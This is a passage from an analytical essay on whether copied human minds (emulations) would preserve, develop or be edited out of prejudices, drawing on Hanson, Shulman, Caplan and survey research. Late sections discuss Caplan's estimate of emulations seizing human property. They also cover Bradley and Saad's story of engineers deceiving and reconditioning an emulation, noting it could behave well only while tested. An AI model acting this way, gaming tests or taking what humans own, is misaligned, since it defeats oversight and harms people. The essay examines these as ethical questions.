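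| Settled by adulthood, and newcomers are less tolerant | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 | 0 |

Only the first row shows undying copies preserving a prejudice that would otherwise have disappeared. In the second, two-thirds of the progress would continue. In the last, the copies would keep the society from getting worse. Someone who fears that undying copies would preserve the prejudices of 2026 should also expect them to preserve its tolerance. People who thought the next generation was becoming more prejudiced would see that as a benefit.

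The second row may be too optimistic, though, because it is based on the assumption that people would keep changing their minds at the same pace without newcomers. In a 2013 Pew poll, about a third of the people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone who was gay. Some of those acquaintances must have been younger relatives and colleagues who had grown up in a more tolerant time and were more willing to come out. If new generations also persuade old ones, a society without newcomers would lose more than the replacement column shows. How much more is unknown, because no country has ever been without young people.

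The worry also assumes that copies would stay in place, but Hanson thinks old emulations would become inflexible and retire. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human, so 300 subjective years would take less than four months. Emulations might then replace one another far faster than human generations do. But the effect of replacement on average prejudice is the rate of turnover multiplied by the difference in prejudice between those who leave and those who arrive. If a new copy made from the state saved in 2026 replaces a retiring Maureen, it has exactly the prejudices that the old one started with. Average prejudice could rise if the retiring copy had become less prejudiced.

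Replacement among the copies would therefore depend on new donors. Biological humans would still die and have children, and their opinions would keep changing in the usual way. How much that mattered would depend on the share of votes and jobs they kept. If undying copies from a fixed set of donors held half the votes in a country, and nothing else changed, replacement would shift the average voter's views by 0.06 standard deviations a decade instead of 0.12.

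Even a complete freeze in values wouldn't amount to lock-in by itself. If the copies of twenty donors never changed their minds, they could still disagree with one another, form different coalitions from year to year, and pass laws that none of them would have chosen alone. For lock-in, copies with one set of values would also have to hold power securely, as they would in Shulman's police state. His resets would prevent changes of mind as well as replacement, so every figure in the last column of the table would be zero for the copies in charge.

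A country could try to prevent this by scanning new people every year and giving their copies a share of the votes. To keep the full 0.12, it would have to transfer 2 percent of the existing copies' votes each year to copies of people who were 0.6 standard deviations less prejudiced. The existing copies would have to agree to this, and those with the most old-fashioned views would have the most to lose.

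## Would emulations form new prejudices of their own?

Maureen's copies would meet groups she never had to form an opinion about. Hanson expects region, age, sex and wealth to divide emulations much as they divide people now, but he adds new divisions between fast and slow minds, large and small clans, physical and virtual workers, and those who remember the human era and those who don't. He also expects life as an emulation to change how copies feel about the old groups, because most copies would be poor.

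### Would poverty make copies less tolerant?

Hanson's forecast starts with prehistoric foragers, who, on his account, lived in small, fairly equal bands that joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. Farming then required people to live in ways that felt unnatural, and farming communities enforced those ways with religion, honour, strict rules and the threat of punishment. Industry made people rich enough to ignore many of those threats, so over the past few centuries they have drifted back towards forager attitudes, which Hanson roughly equates with liberal ones. Emulations on near-subsistence wages would lack that wealth, so the old pressures would work on them again. Interviewed by Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson called the assumption behind this forecast "certainly questionable" but plausible enough.

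In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Caspar Oesterheld quotes Robin Hanson's prediction in *The Age of Em* that emulations would care more about honour, religion, patriotism, self-control and politeness, and less about tolerance and self-expression. They would more readily accept ranking by sex, age and class, and violence against foreigners, children, slaves and animals would bother them less. However, Hanson expects attitudes to sexual activity to stay relaxed. Older applicants might benefit from greater acceptance of ranking by age, since farming societies have usually ranked the old above the young.

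In his earlier blog post *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson suggests that farmer habits would also be useful to emulations. For example, religious copies might accept deletion more calmly when a more efficient version was ready. A reader replied that such copies might fear hell instead.

The historian Ian Morris tells a similar story in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), but with a different cause. He argues that values follow from what works in a given economy. In his account, farming societies that accepted kings and fixed ranks outcompeted those that didn't, and industrial societies do better when they treat people as interchangeable. If Morris is right, poverty alone wouldn't make emulations intolerant. Their tolerance would depend on whether intolerance was an advantage in an economy of copies, and a firm that refused to hire from a disliked group would presumably still lose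 good workers. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor doubts that industry increased the need for interchangeable people by much, and couldn't work out how to apply Morris's ideas to new situations.

Hanson recently tried a rough test of the historical part. For *Staying Like Foragers*, on Overcoming Bias, he asked three AI language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, the share that went towards forager ways was 37 percent between 1400 and 1726, 59 and 65 percent in the next two centuries, and 89 percent in the last century.

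The rise fits the theory, but the models chose the changes and scored them, and their training data probably included Hanson's theory. A result of 59 out of 100 is also within the range that coin tosses would quite often produce. And the test doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, because literacy, cities and contraception spread over the same centuries.

### What surveys of rich and poor countries show

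Hanson also cites the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, whose book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) used surveys from 81 societies with about 85 percent of the world's population. People in richer countries tended to score higher on what Inglehart and Welzel call self-expression values, which include trust in others and acceptance of homosexuality, while people in poorer countries put more weight on economic and physical security.

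José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that the survey questions measure the same thing only within a small number of rich democracies, so comparing rich and poor countries' scores may be misleading. Inglehart and Welzel disagreed. Countries also differ in religion, schooling and government, any of which might explain the pattern. Caplan's objection that income hardly predicts an individual's conservatism still applies.

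Another part of Inglehart's theory casts doubt on the forecast. He held that people's priorities mostly reflect how secure they felt while growing up, and only partly how secure they feel now. Most of the first donors would probably come from rich countries. If Maureen grew up with enough to eat and a doctor nearby, her copies would remember that childhood however little they earned. The surveys of adults' values support this, since people past 40 changed little. Emulations who grew up in the new economy might be different, but Hanson expects them to be rare.

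It is also unclear whether an emulation on low wages would feel insecure. Hanson thinks it needn't suffer hunger, sickness or unexpected death. But it could still lose its job and then the hardware it runs on, and an emulation that worried about this every month might well become as anxious about outsiders as a poor farmer.

### Judging people by their clan

Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to know one another very well and to discriminate against rarer ones. This would be more excusable than most group-based judgments, because knowing someone's clan would be far more informative than knowing, for example, that they were over sixty.

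Suppose that two groups take a test of software skill. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random member of the better group beats a random member of the other is:

chance = Φ(gap between averages / (spread × √2))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Groups | Gap between averages | Spread within each group | Chance that the member of the better group scores higher |
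|---|---|---|---|
| People under and over sixty | 3 | 10 | 58% |
| Two clans soon after copying | 10 | 3 | 99% |
| The same clans after decades of separate lives | 10 | 10 | 76% |

An employer who judged applicants only by age would be wrong about 42 pairs in 100, while one who judged them by clan soon after copying would be wrong about one. Copies of one donor start out identical, so one Rosa's behavior is excellent evidence of how the next will behave. That evidence gets worse as the copies' lives diverge, and a Rosa who had spent thirty years training surgeons might reasonably resent an employer who still judged her by Rosas who had never left recruitment.

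Even an employer with no dislike of anyone could keep a rare clan out. Suppose that 10,000 Rosas have worked as recruiters and 9,000 did well, while only four Devs have tried it and all four did well. Four is a small number, so a careful employer would combine it with how recruiters do in general. If 70 percent of recruiters do well, and the employer gives that fact the weight of ten earlier trials, then:

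estimated chance of doing well = (7 + successes) / (10 + trials)

This comes to 90 percent for the Rosas and 11/14, or 79 percent, for the Devs, despite the Devs' perfect record. The Devs would need 20 successes in a row to match the Rosas, and they won't get them if every employer makes the same calculation. Their true success rate could then be 95 percent without anyone finding out.

Economists call this statistical discrimination. The employer's belief is reasonable given the evidence, but turning Dev away is still discriminatory, because he would have got the job with the same ability and a more common name. Collecting the missing evidence can take years with living people, but with emulations an employer could start 100 Devs and give each a trial. If 95 did well, the estimate for the clan would rise to 93 percent, and the employer should prefer the Devs. An employer who refused to run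 a cheap trial, or who ran it and ignored the result, could no longer claim that the preference was inferred from the evidence.

The Rosas doing the hiring might have their own reasons not to run the trial. Hanson expects favouritism within clans to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does today, and thinks emulations would need strong policies against it. A Rosa could easily mistake favouring her own clan for good judgement, because she does know more about Rosas than about anyone else.

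### Fast minds and slow minds

Hanson thinks running an emulation twice as fast would cost about twice as much over a wide range of speeds. Emulations who often talk to one another would want similar speeds, so speeds would cluster, with each cluster perhaps eight times faster than the one below it.

Hanson expects the clusters to become social classes. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that a fast mind can out-think a slow one in an argument and coordinate more tasks, so the fast would take the top jobs, earn more and own more of the firm. Bosses might expect to read emotions directly from their subordinates' hardware while keeping their own feelings private. Retired emulations running very slowly would be at the bottom. In the interview with Fitch, Hanson compares them to ghosts because they would be out of touch, preoccupied with the past and easy to ignore.

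Suppose one Maureen runs eight times as fast as another. If the slow Maureen pauses for five seconds before answering a question, the fast one experiences a 40-second wait. She might conclude that the slow one is stupid, although they have the same mind. The two would also share less and less culture. Hanson gives the example of a slow emulation who speeds up for a visit and hears some new music. By the time the visitor has told friends at home, the fast emulations have moved on to other music.

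An emulation can't change its clan, but it can change its speed by renting different hardware. Contempt for the slow would therefore be closer to snobbery about money than to racism. But an emulation that couldn't afford faster hardware would be as stuck as someone born into a low caste.

### How little it takes to divide people

Clan and speed are real differences, but Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed in 1971 that people will favour their own group even when the difference means almost nothing. They told 14- and 15-year-old schoolboys in Bristol that the groups were based on their guesses of the number of dots on a screen or, in another experiment, on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The groups were actually random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He couldn't give himself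 anything.

One set of choices ranged from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The 19 and 25 option was better for both recipients, but many boys gave up points for their own group to keep it ahead. Tajfel and Michael Billig found favouritism again in 1973 when they told boys that a coin toss had decided the groups.

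In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results on cooperation from experiments with artificial and real groups. People cooperated more with their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random person dealing with their own group would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with another group about 59 percent of the time. The gap came more from kindness to insiders than from hostility to outsiders. It was larger when both sides knew each other's group, which suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect the same in return.

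A faithful emulation should tend to favour its own group, since its donor almost certainly did. Hanson expects clans to keep their members from competing with one another, but work teams could still divide them. If a company put 50 copies of Maureen in a Red office and 50 in a Blue one, Tajfel's results suggest that the Reds would soon be slightly more helpful to other Reds than to Blues. The experiments don't show that such mild favouritism grows into hatred.

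### Race and sex when bodies are a choice

If Dev can appear in any body, a stranger can no longer learn much about his ancestry from his skin, but might still learn it from his name. Everyone would know who the Devs' donor was and where he came from, so a copy that had inherited a racial prejudice could direct it at the whole clan, whatever bodies its members used.

Some evidence suggests that a new division can make people notice race less. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2001) showed participants photographs of players from two basketball teams, along with remarks from an argument between the teams, and then asked them to match the remarks to the speakers. People who categorise speakers by race tend to confuse speakers of the same race, and at first the participants did so. When shirt colours marked the teams, and both teams included Black and White players, these mistakes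 became much less common after less than four minutes with the new groups. Clans and work teams might have a similar effect on emulations. But the experiment measured which categories people noticed, not whether they disliked anybody, and confusion between speakers of the same sex was much harder to reduce.

Sex might also remain important because emulations may be mostly male. Oesterheld reads *The Age of Em* as suggesting this, on the grounds that workaholics tend to be men. Hanson denies having predicted it, and says in *Future Gender Is Far*, on Overcoming Bias, that either sex might end up supplying more of the workers. He was answering a review by Joseph Gelfer, who argued that attitudes to gender have changed so much in the past fifty years that the first donors will probably think differently from people today. Hanson objects that Gelfer offers only a general trend towards improvement.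 Gelfer's point about what donors will believe is still fair, though it is little help in estimating how many of them will be men.

One of Hanson's solutions to unequal demand for male and female workers could create a new prejudice. If employers wanted twice as much work from men as from women, couples could stay together with the man running twice as fast. There would be equal numbers of each sex, but the women would be slower, and Hanson expects emulations to look down on slow emulations. An employer who met mostly slow women might start to associate slowness with being female.

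### Pressures in both directions

Oesterheld goes beyond the farmer forecast and lists other ways an emulation's circumstances might affect its values. Some should make emulations kinder than people are now.

| Circumstance | Possible effect on values |
|---|---|
| Emulations don't need to eat animals or test drugs on them | More concern for animals |
| They are digital minds themselves | Rejection of bias against digital minds |
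| Most have no children | More compassion for others |
| Most are 50 or older in subjective years | Less support for war |
| Employers select for intelligence and productivity | More cooperation, and more willingness to trade with foreigners |
| They can avoid most suffering | Less concern about the suffering of others |
| Damage to nature can't easily kill them | Less concern for the environment |
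| They work long hours for low pay | Less money and time for charity |
| They make many short-lived copies | More concern for clans, and less for individuals |
| Ruthless countries or parents may be the first to offer children for scanning | More psychopathic traits among emulations |

The first row is based on the idea that people who eat animals have a motive to think animals don't matter much. Hanson's forecast suggests the opposite, since his farmer-like emulations would be less bothered by cruelty to animals. The row about children draws on research by Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, who found that thinking about caring for a child increased people's bias against a threatening group.

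Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does and says that each argument should shift a probability by a few percentage points at most. That seems about right. If six of the rows each moved the chance of a more tolerant society by 2 points in one direction, and four each moved it by 2 points in the other, the net change would be only 4 points.

An emulation could also reject bias against digital minds and be thoroughly prejudiced against biological ones.

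### Humans against emulations

In 1994, Hanson expected a backlash. He wrote that voters already lose their composure over competition from foreign workers, so they could react much more strongly to "machine-people" with strange values and low wages.

Caplan (2016) thinks humans would feel little sympathy for emulations, because empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. In a follow-up post, Caplan (2016) expects people to treat emulations worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He offers thin evidence for this, citing episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's feelings change the moment they learn that someone is a machine. Readers replied with stories in which people feel for robots, and one pointed out that neither kind of story is much evidence of what people would do.

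Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and indifference would not harm them if they weren't. But if they were, a human who regarded Maureen's copy as a game character would be denying that she could suffer at all, which goes further than most prejudices she might have brought with her.

Emulations could also hold humans in contempt. Hanson expects them to feel grateful to humans but not to respect them, because humans would be slow and unable to earn wages. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's blog, thought emulated managers would empathise with their emulated staff for the same reasons human managers do, but was less sure they would act as if they had empathy for humans.

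Humans would also own much of the wealth. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave it alone, as workers today leave pensioners' savings alone. In his review for Econlib (2016), Caplan answers with arithmetic. If each generation of emulations has a probability p of seizing human property, and n generations pass in one human year, then:

chance of seizure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5 percent and n is 100 generations a year, the chance is about 40 percent, which is Caplan's figure. The result depends heavily on n. At a thousand times human speed, with a new generation every 30 subjective years, n would be about 33 and the chance would be 15 percent. The formula also assumes that the risk never changes, although long habits of trade might reduce it and growing grievance might raise it. Caplan doesn't expect the seizure to happen, because he thinks owners would select emulations for docility.

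Hanson's 1994 paper proposes integration as the best protection against violence between uploads and ordinary people. He argues that short people don't rise up and kill all the tall ones because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. He says violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners. He therefore wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

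### Would contact help?

Experiments give this proposal some support. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) reviewed 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact with another group and measured the result at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial prejudice in adults over 25. Hanson expects most working emulations to be at least 50 in subjective years, so the best evidence comes from people much younger than they would be.

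Salma Mousa (2020) tested contact in a harsher setting, among Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that also included Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. But they weren't clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul, and their stated attitudes to Muslims in general didn't consistently improve.

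If emulations responded in the same way, their explicit attitudes would change last, if at all. A copy of Maureen who worked with humans might treat those humans well and still vote to cut other humans' pensions.

Speed would make contact and lasting friendship harder for emulations and humans than for the short and tall people in Hanson's example. An hour's conversation with a human would last about 42 days for an emulation running a thousand times faster. A firm could slow one Maureen to human speed and put her on a mixed team, but the fast Maureens would still make no human friends, and they might look down on the slow one. If the firm used a short-lived copy for each meeting, any friendship would end when it deleted the copy.

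### How far can human social science be stretched?

All of these forecasts apply findings about living people to minds that can be copied and sped up. In *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander doubts that anyone can predict such a society in detail. He checks 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900, which Hanson cites as an example of good long-range forecasting, and judges only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins did best with technology slightly beyond what he already had, such as sending pictures over long distances. He did much worse on how people would live and judge one another, predicting for instance that anyone who couldn't walk ten miles at a stretch would count as a weakling. Hanson claims only that his analysis should usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent after allowing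 for the chance that they don't.

Caplan, by contrast, thinks Hanson exaggerates how much people have already changed, because Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians make at least as much sense to him as modern writers do. If human nature is that constant, the farmer forecast is somewhat less convincing, but Tajfel's results are a better guide to how emulations would behave.

Alexander's deeper objection is that Hanson's emulations are too human. They fall in love, take holidays and form clans, even though their employers could change their brains. An employer could use drugs to keep a worker on task, or control the brain's reward system so that the worker enjoyed the task. Such an emulation might not care who belonged to which clan. But an employer might equally find that fierce loyalty to the team raised output, and strengthen that instead. These experiments all studied people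 whose brains had not been altered, so they may not predict how such emulations would behave.

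## Could prejudice be edited out of an emulation?

An employer who disliked how Maureen's copies treated older applicants could try to change them by teaching or persuading them, as one would a living colleague, or by altering their software to imitate a drug or a brain operation. The employer could also make small changes to thousands of copies, keep the one that behaved best and delete the rest. Psychologists have tried teaching and persuasion on many thousands of living people, but they have hardly tested drugs for this purpose. The third method is still only a proposal.

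### Teaching and persuasion

Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) ran the largest comparison of quick methods as a contest, reported in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*. Research teams submitted exercises of about five minutes that might lower people's implicit preference for White over Black people. Lai and colleagues tested 17 exercises on 17,021 people in the United States, none of them Black, and let the teams revise their entries between rounds.

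Eight of the 17 exercises worked. The most effective was a second-person story in which a White man beats the reader up and a Black man rescues them. In the last round, people who had read it averaged 0.16 on the race version of the implicit association test, compared with 0.42 for people who had done no exercise. Practice at guessing a Black person's feelings had no effect, and neither did imagining a pleasant meeting with a Black stranger. No exercise consistently changed what people said about the two groups.

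The researchers also told some participants how to cheat on the test, and in the last round this group averaged 0.15. So a lower score alone doesn't show that an association has weakened. Several of the successful exercises came close to coaching, since they told people to think "Black = good" while taking the test.

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, a sequel with the same main title, tested how long the effects lasted. They gave each of 6,321 students one of eight exercises, the instructions for cheating, or nothing. All nine treatments lowered scores immediately, but none had a reliable effect when the students retook the test hours or days later. The table gives average scores from the larger of the two experiments, in which students came back after about two days.

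| | Before | Straight afterwards | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Story about an attack and a rescue | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Instructions for cheating | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Students who came back early showed no more lasting change than those who came back late, so the effects probably disappeared within about a day.

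Fading would matter less for software. An operator could have a copy of Maureen read a story about a heroic 70-year-old programmer, save its state a minute later, and start every working copy from that state. If each copy worked for only an hour, it would always have read the story recently.

The copies might still treat applicants no better. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, most of them about relations between groups. On average, even the most effective types of method changed implicit scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They changed stated attitudes less than that, and behaviour hardly at all. The researchers also found no evidence that changes in implicit scores caused the changes in attitudes or behaviour.

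A test for such a chain multiplies its links:

effect passed on through the score = effect of the method on the score × effect of the score on behaviour

Suppose the story lowers a copy's score by 0.3 standard deviations. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 between score and behaviour. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the copy's behaviour would improve by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little for anyone watching it at work to notice.

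These results come mostly from brief exercises. Only 3 percent of the samples that Forscher and colleagues collected went through an intensive programme of several sessions, and they warn that poor measurement may have hidden a real link. In *Prejudice Reduction* (2020), Paluck, Porat and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and classed 76 percent as "light touch", meaning cheap, easy and under ten minutes long. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that journals mostly published the successes. The most careful experiments in real settings often found limited effects.

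A copy running at 260 times human speed could take a ten-year course in a fortnight. No living person has tried such a course, and ten-minute exercises are a poor guide to its effects. The copy would also change in other ways over those ten years, and its employer might not want some of those changes.

### Simulated drugs and surgery

In an experiment published in 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 White volunteers either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo, without telling them which. Propranolol blocks some of the receptors through which adrenaline and noradrenaline act, and doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and anxiety. An hour or two later, the volunteers took the race version of the implicit association test. Those on the placebo showed the usual preference for White people, while those on propranolol showed no clear preference on average. The drug lowered their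 heart rates but didn't affect their mood or what they said about Black people.

With about 18 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. Small experiments that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. The volunteers took a single dose, and the researchers didn't measure how the volunteers treated other people. Being calmer might also change how someone responds to the test without changing their associations.

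Imitating propranolol in an emulation would require noradrenaline receptors for it to block, and most current models of brains leave such chemical signals out. Propranolol also slows the heart, and Azevedo and colleagues' experiments suggest that signals from the heart can affect racial bias, so the simulated drug might work differently in an emulation without a heart. Terbeck and colleagues suspected that the drug worked by damping an emotional response. That might help a donor who was afraid of some group, but Maureen thinks older people are bad with computers and isn't afraid of them.

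An operator could block the noradrenaline receptors in just one small region of the emulated brain, or leave them blocked for a century, which no doctor can do. But noradrenaline also helps people stay alert and remember emotional events, so blocking it might dull the copy's mind as well as reduce its prejudice.

Simulated surgery would mean silencing part of the model. Brain injuries can be associated with either stronger or weaker stereotypes, so the operator would have to try different regions and see what happened. If the result was bad, the operator could restore a saved state, which a surgeon can't do.

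### Trial and deletion

Shulman describes a search that requires no theory of how the brain works:

1. The operator makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation.
2. Different copies get different treatments, such as a new teaching method or a software change that mimics a drug, an operation or a genetic difference.
3. The operator tests them all.
4. The best copies become the template for the next generation, and the operator deletes the rest to free their hardware.

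Shulman proposes trying software changes on copies of an emulation, mainly to raise productivity, and expects most of the changes to leave the copies mentally ill or impaired. The same method could be used to look for less prejudiced copies. If a million copies each took a one-hour test, together they would experience about 114 years of testing.

Hanson expects brains to remain so poorly understood that engineers will find only a few useful tweaks. How much further trial and error could get depends on whether improvements come in small steps. Suppose that removing a prejudice takes three particular changes, and that a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If each change helps a little by itself, the operator can find them one after another, in any order, in about 1,800 trials. If they help only in combination, a random set of three edits would succeed about six times in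 a billion tries, since the three changes could come in any of six orders. In that case, Hanson is probably right about most prejudices.

The search also depends on the test. Maureen scores 0.4 on the age version of the implicit association test, and the standard error estimated earlier for a single score was 0.28. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 edited copies and none of the edits does anything. The luckiest of 1,000 scores will typically lie about 3.24 standard errors from the average:

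0.4 − 3.24 × 0.28 ≈ −0.51

The winner would appear to strongly prefer older people, but it would still be the same Maureen. The operator could catch this error by making 100 copies of the winner and repeating the test on them.

Retesting wouldn't catch an edit that lowered the score without reducing prejudice. In the 2016 experiments, Lai and colleagues found that telling people how to cheat lowered their scores about twice as much as the best honest exercise. A blind search might likewise find copies that slowed down in the easy half of the test before it found any that were fairer. The operator would do better to choose copies by their decisions on matched job applications.

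### One attempted edit

More knowledgeable engineers might try to change one belief, such as Maureen's guess that 70 percent of applicants over sixty would struggle with the records software. They could show a copy hundreds of older faces and job histories, record which connections between neurons were active when it thought of computer trouble, and weaken those connections. The copy's test score might then fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and its guess from 70 percent to 20 percent, the same as its guess for applicants under thirty.

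The next week, a 64-year-old new recruit tells the copy that she can't log in and is too embarrassed to ask her manager. The old Maureen would have recognised the problem at once and booked her some training, but the edited copy is slow to see what is wrong.

One of the simplest mathematical models of memory, the linear associator, shows why this could happen. Each cue, such as "older applicant", is a pattern of active neurons, and the same connections store what the brain associates with many different cues. If an engineer weakens the link between one cue and a response by an amount λ, then for any other cue:

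loss of the same response = λ × overlap between the two cues

The overlap is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. Suppose the engineers weaken the link between "older applicant" and "computer trouble" by 0.5, and that "older recruit who can't log in" has an overlap of 0.8 with "older applicant". Then the link Maureen needs to understand the new recruit weakens by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, nearly as much as the one the engineers meant to change. Real brains are far more complicated, but they also use the same neurons for more than one purpose.

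Other losses might take longer to appear. The copy might forget the 64-year-old who rebuilt the staff rota, since that memory also connects older people with computers. It might stop thinking of older staff as reliable. It might also check itself for unfairness less often, if noticing a person's age used to prompt the check.

The new guess might also be wrong. If 35 percent of applicants over sixty struggled with the software, the copy would have gone from overestimating to underestimating the problem, and might stop offering help to people who needed it. Teaching has an advantage because results from the software course could move the copy's guess towards the true figure.

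Amodio and Cikara (2021) review neuroscience research on how people sort one another into groups, how prejudice affects perception, emotion and decisions, and how people control it. Editing any of those processes could affect much more than one prejudice. Bradley and Saad (2025) raise a similar problem about pain in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. Developing an emulation with its pain centre disabled might spare it some suffering, but would probably also make it function worse.

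### Would the edit take away a freedom?

Suppose the engineers became good enough to avoid these side effects. The philosopher Thomas Douglas defended edits of this general kind in a 2008 paper, *Moral Enhancement*, which was about living people and drugs or other biomedical treatments. One of his examples is a strong aversion to certain racial groups. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some emotions get in the way of good motives, and a racial aversion can do this by interfering with sympathy and fair judgement.
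2. A person who weakened such an emotion could expect to have better motives afterwards.
3. That gives the person a good reason to do it.
4. If the person chooses freely and the treatment has no other bad effects, the usual objections to enhancement aren't strong enough to make it wrong.

Douglas argues against the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong, so he only needs to show that it is sometimes permissible. He doesn't claim that anyone may impose it on others.

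John Harris, another philosopher, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He thinks racial aversion tends to rest on false beliefs and careless generalisation, rather than being a brute reaction like a fear of spiders, so education is the better remedy. He also thinks strong dislikes are part of moral life, since a decent person feels an aversion to cruelty, and a treatment that dulled emotions might not distinguish that aversion from prejudice. His best-known objection, about freedom, borrows Milton's idea that people must be free to fall. Harris sees little virtue in good conduct if a person couldn't have done otherwise.

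Douglas replied in 2013 that these worries show only that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong. An aversion can stop people from acting as they think they should, so weakening it may make them freer. Even where some freedom is lost, the moral improvement might be worth it. He conceded that Harris's worry about changing the wrong emotions might become a more serious objection with further argument.

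The reply about freedom works well for Maureen. She ranks universalism first, rates older and younger workers equally, and would be upset to see how she had filled the software course. Weakening the association would help her do what she already wants, and she could still choose to turn older people away. The reply works less well for a donor who has thought about immigrants for years and dislikes them on principle. An edit that removed that attitude would replace the donor's considered view with somebody else's, even if the new view was better.

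Harris also has a point about Maureen. Her problem is largely a mistaken belief, so an employer should probably show her the evidence before editing her neurons.

### Emma

Douglas assumes that the person with the prejudice chooses the treatment. Bradley and Saad imagine a mind that never gets that choice. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, averaging many of her settings across them. She isn't an emulation of any one volunteer, and her brain hardly works at first. The company needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error to produce a coherent mind.

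OpenMind then sets out to make Emma's goals safe for humanity. Engineers place her in virtual situations without telling her, and often trick her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a choice they don't like, they erase her memory, adjust her settings and test her again. They induce stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. By the end, she holds the approved values deeply and feels that they are her own.

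Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs Emma: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. People readily recognise each of these as a wrong when the victim is human. Bradley and Saad claim that there is a strong presumption against the process, which its defenders would have to overcome. They don't predict that emulations will have lives like Emma's, or say that nobody could shape a mind's values decently.

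The conflict is hard to avoid because the methods that make the result trustworthy also seem wrong. If Emma knew she was being tested, she could behave well until her release, so the engineers have to deceive her. A laboratory that gave Maureen's copies fake job applications would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it used Shulman's search, it would also destroy nearly every copy it made.

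Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one individual can't make up for a wrong to another, just as a thief can't repay a victim by giving a present to a stranger. On their view, even if the laboratory's final copy had an excellent life, that wouldn't make up for the wrong done to the deleted copies.

A better defence would be that the older people whom Maureen's copies would otherwise turn away have a claim to fair treatment and never agreed to suffer for her mistakes. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of harming some individuals for the greater good, given how often people have used that excuse to mistreat outsiders, but they don't rule it out. In this case the employer has a less harmful option. The hospital's fixed scoring sheet already got older applicants a fair share of the job offers without changing anything in Maureen's head, and an employer could use another one for the software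 course. Deleting thousands of copies to achieve the same result would be very hard to justify.

The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1 percent. At 1 percent, deleting a million copies would be as bad in expectation as deleting 10,000 beings whose interests certainly matter that much.

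### Whose consent counts?

Before the scan, Maureen could sign a form allowing the laboratory to remove her bias against older workers from her copy. The copy would remember signing it and, at first, would have the same reasons for agreeing. But Maureen would be dead, and the copy would have to live with the result. If it changed its mind on waking, her signature would be a weak reason to go ahead, much as a signed consent form is a weak reason to operate on a patient who has since withdrawn consent.

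The copy also can't protect itself. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation can't accept or refuse its own creation, and that anyone with access to its computer could alter or erase its mind. He compares this to a device hidden in a child's body that lets someone else change the child's personality or kill the child. He thinks bringing such a child into existence would be permissible in a world where everyone always acted justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how well institutions restrain whoever controls the device, and he prefers several competing institutions to a single central authority. On this view, the copy's consent would need outside protection, since the employer who asked for it could also edit the copy until it agreed.

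Emma's consent would come too late to help. Bradley and Saad ask how OpenMind could get her permission for the process that makes her able to give it. The company would also have to inform her fully while deceiving her for safety's sake, and her consent at one stage might not hold after the next stage changes her. Maureen's copy is in a better position to consent because it wakes up as an adult with its own values. An employer could explain the edit to the copy, show it the evidence about the software course and wait for an answer.

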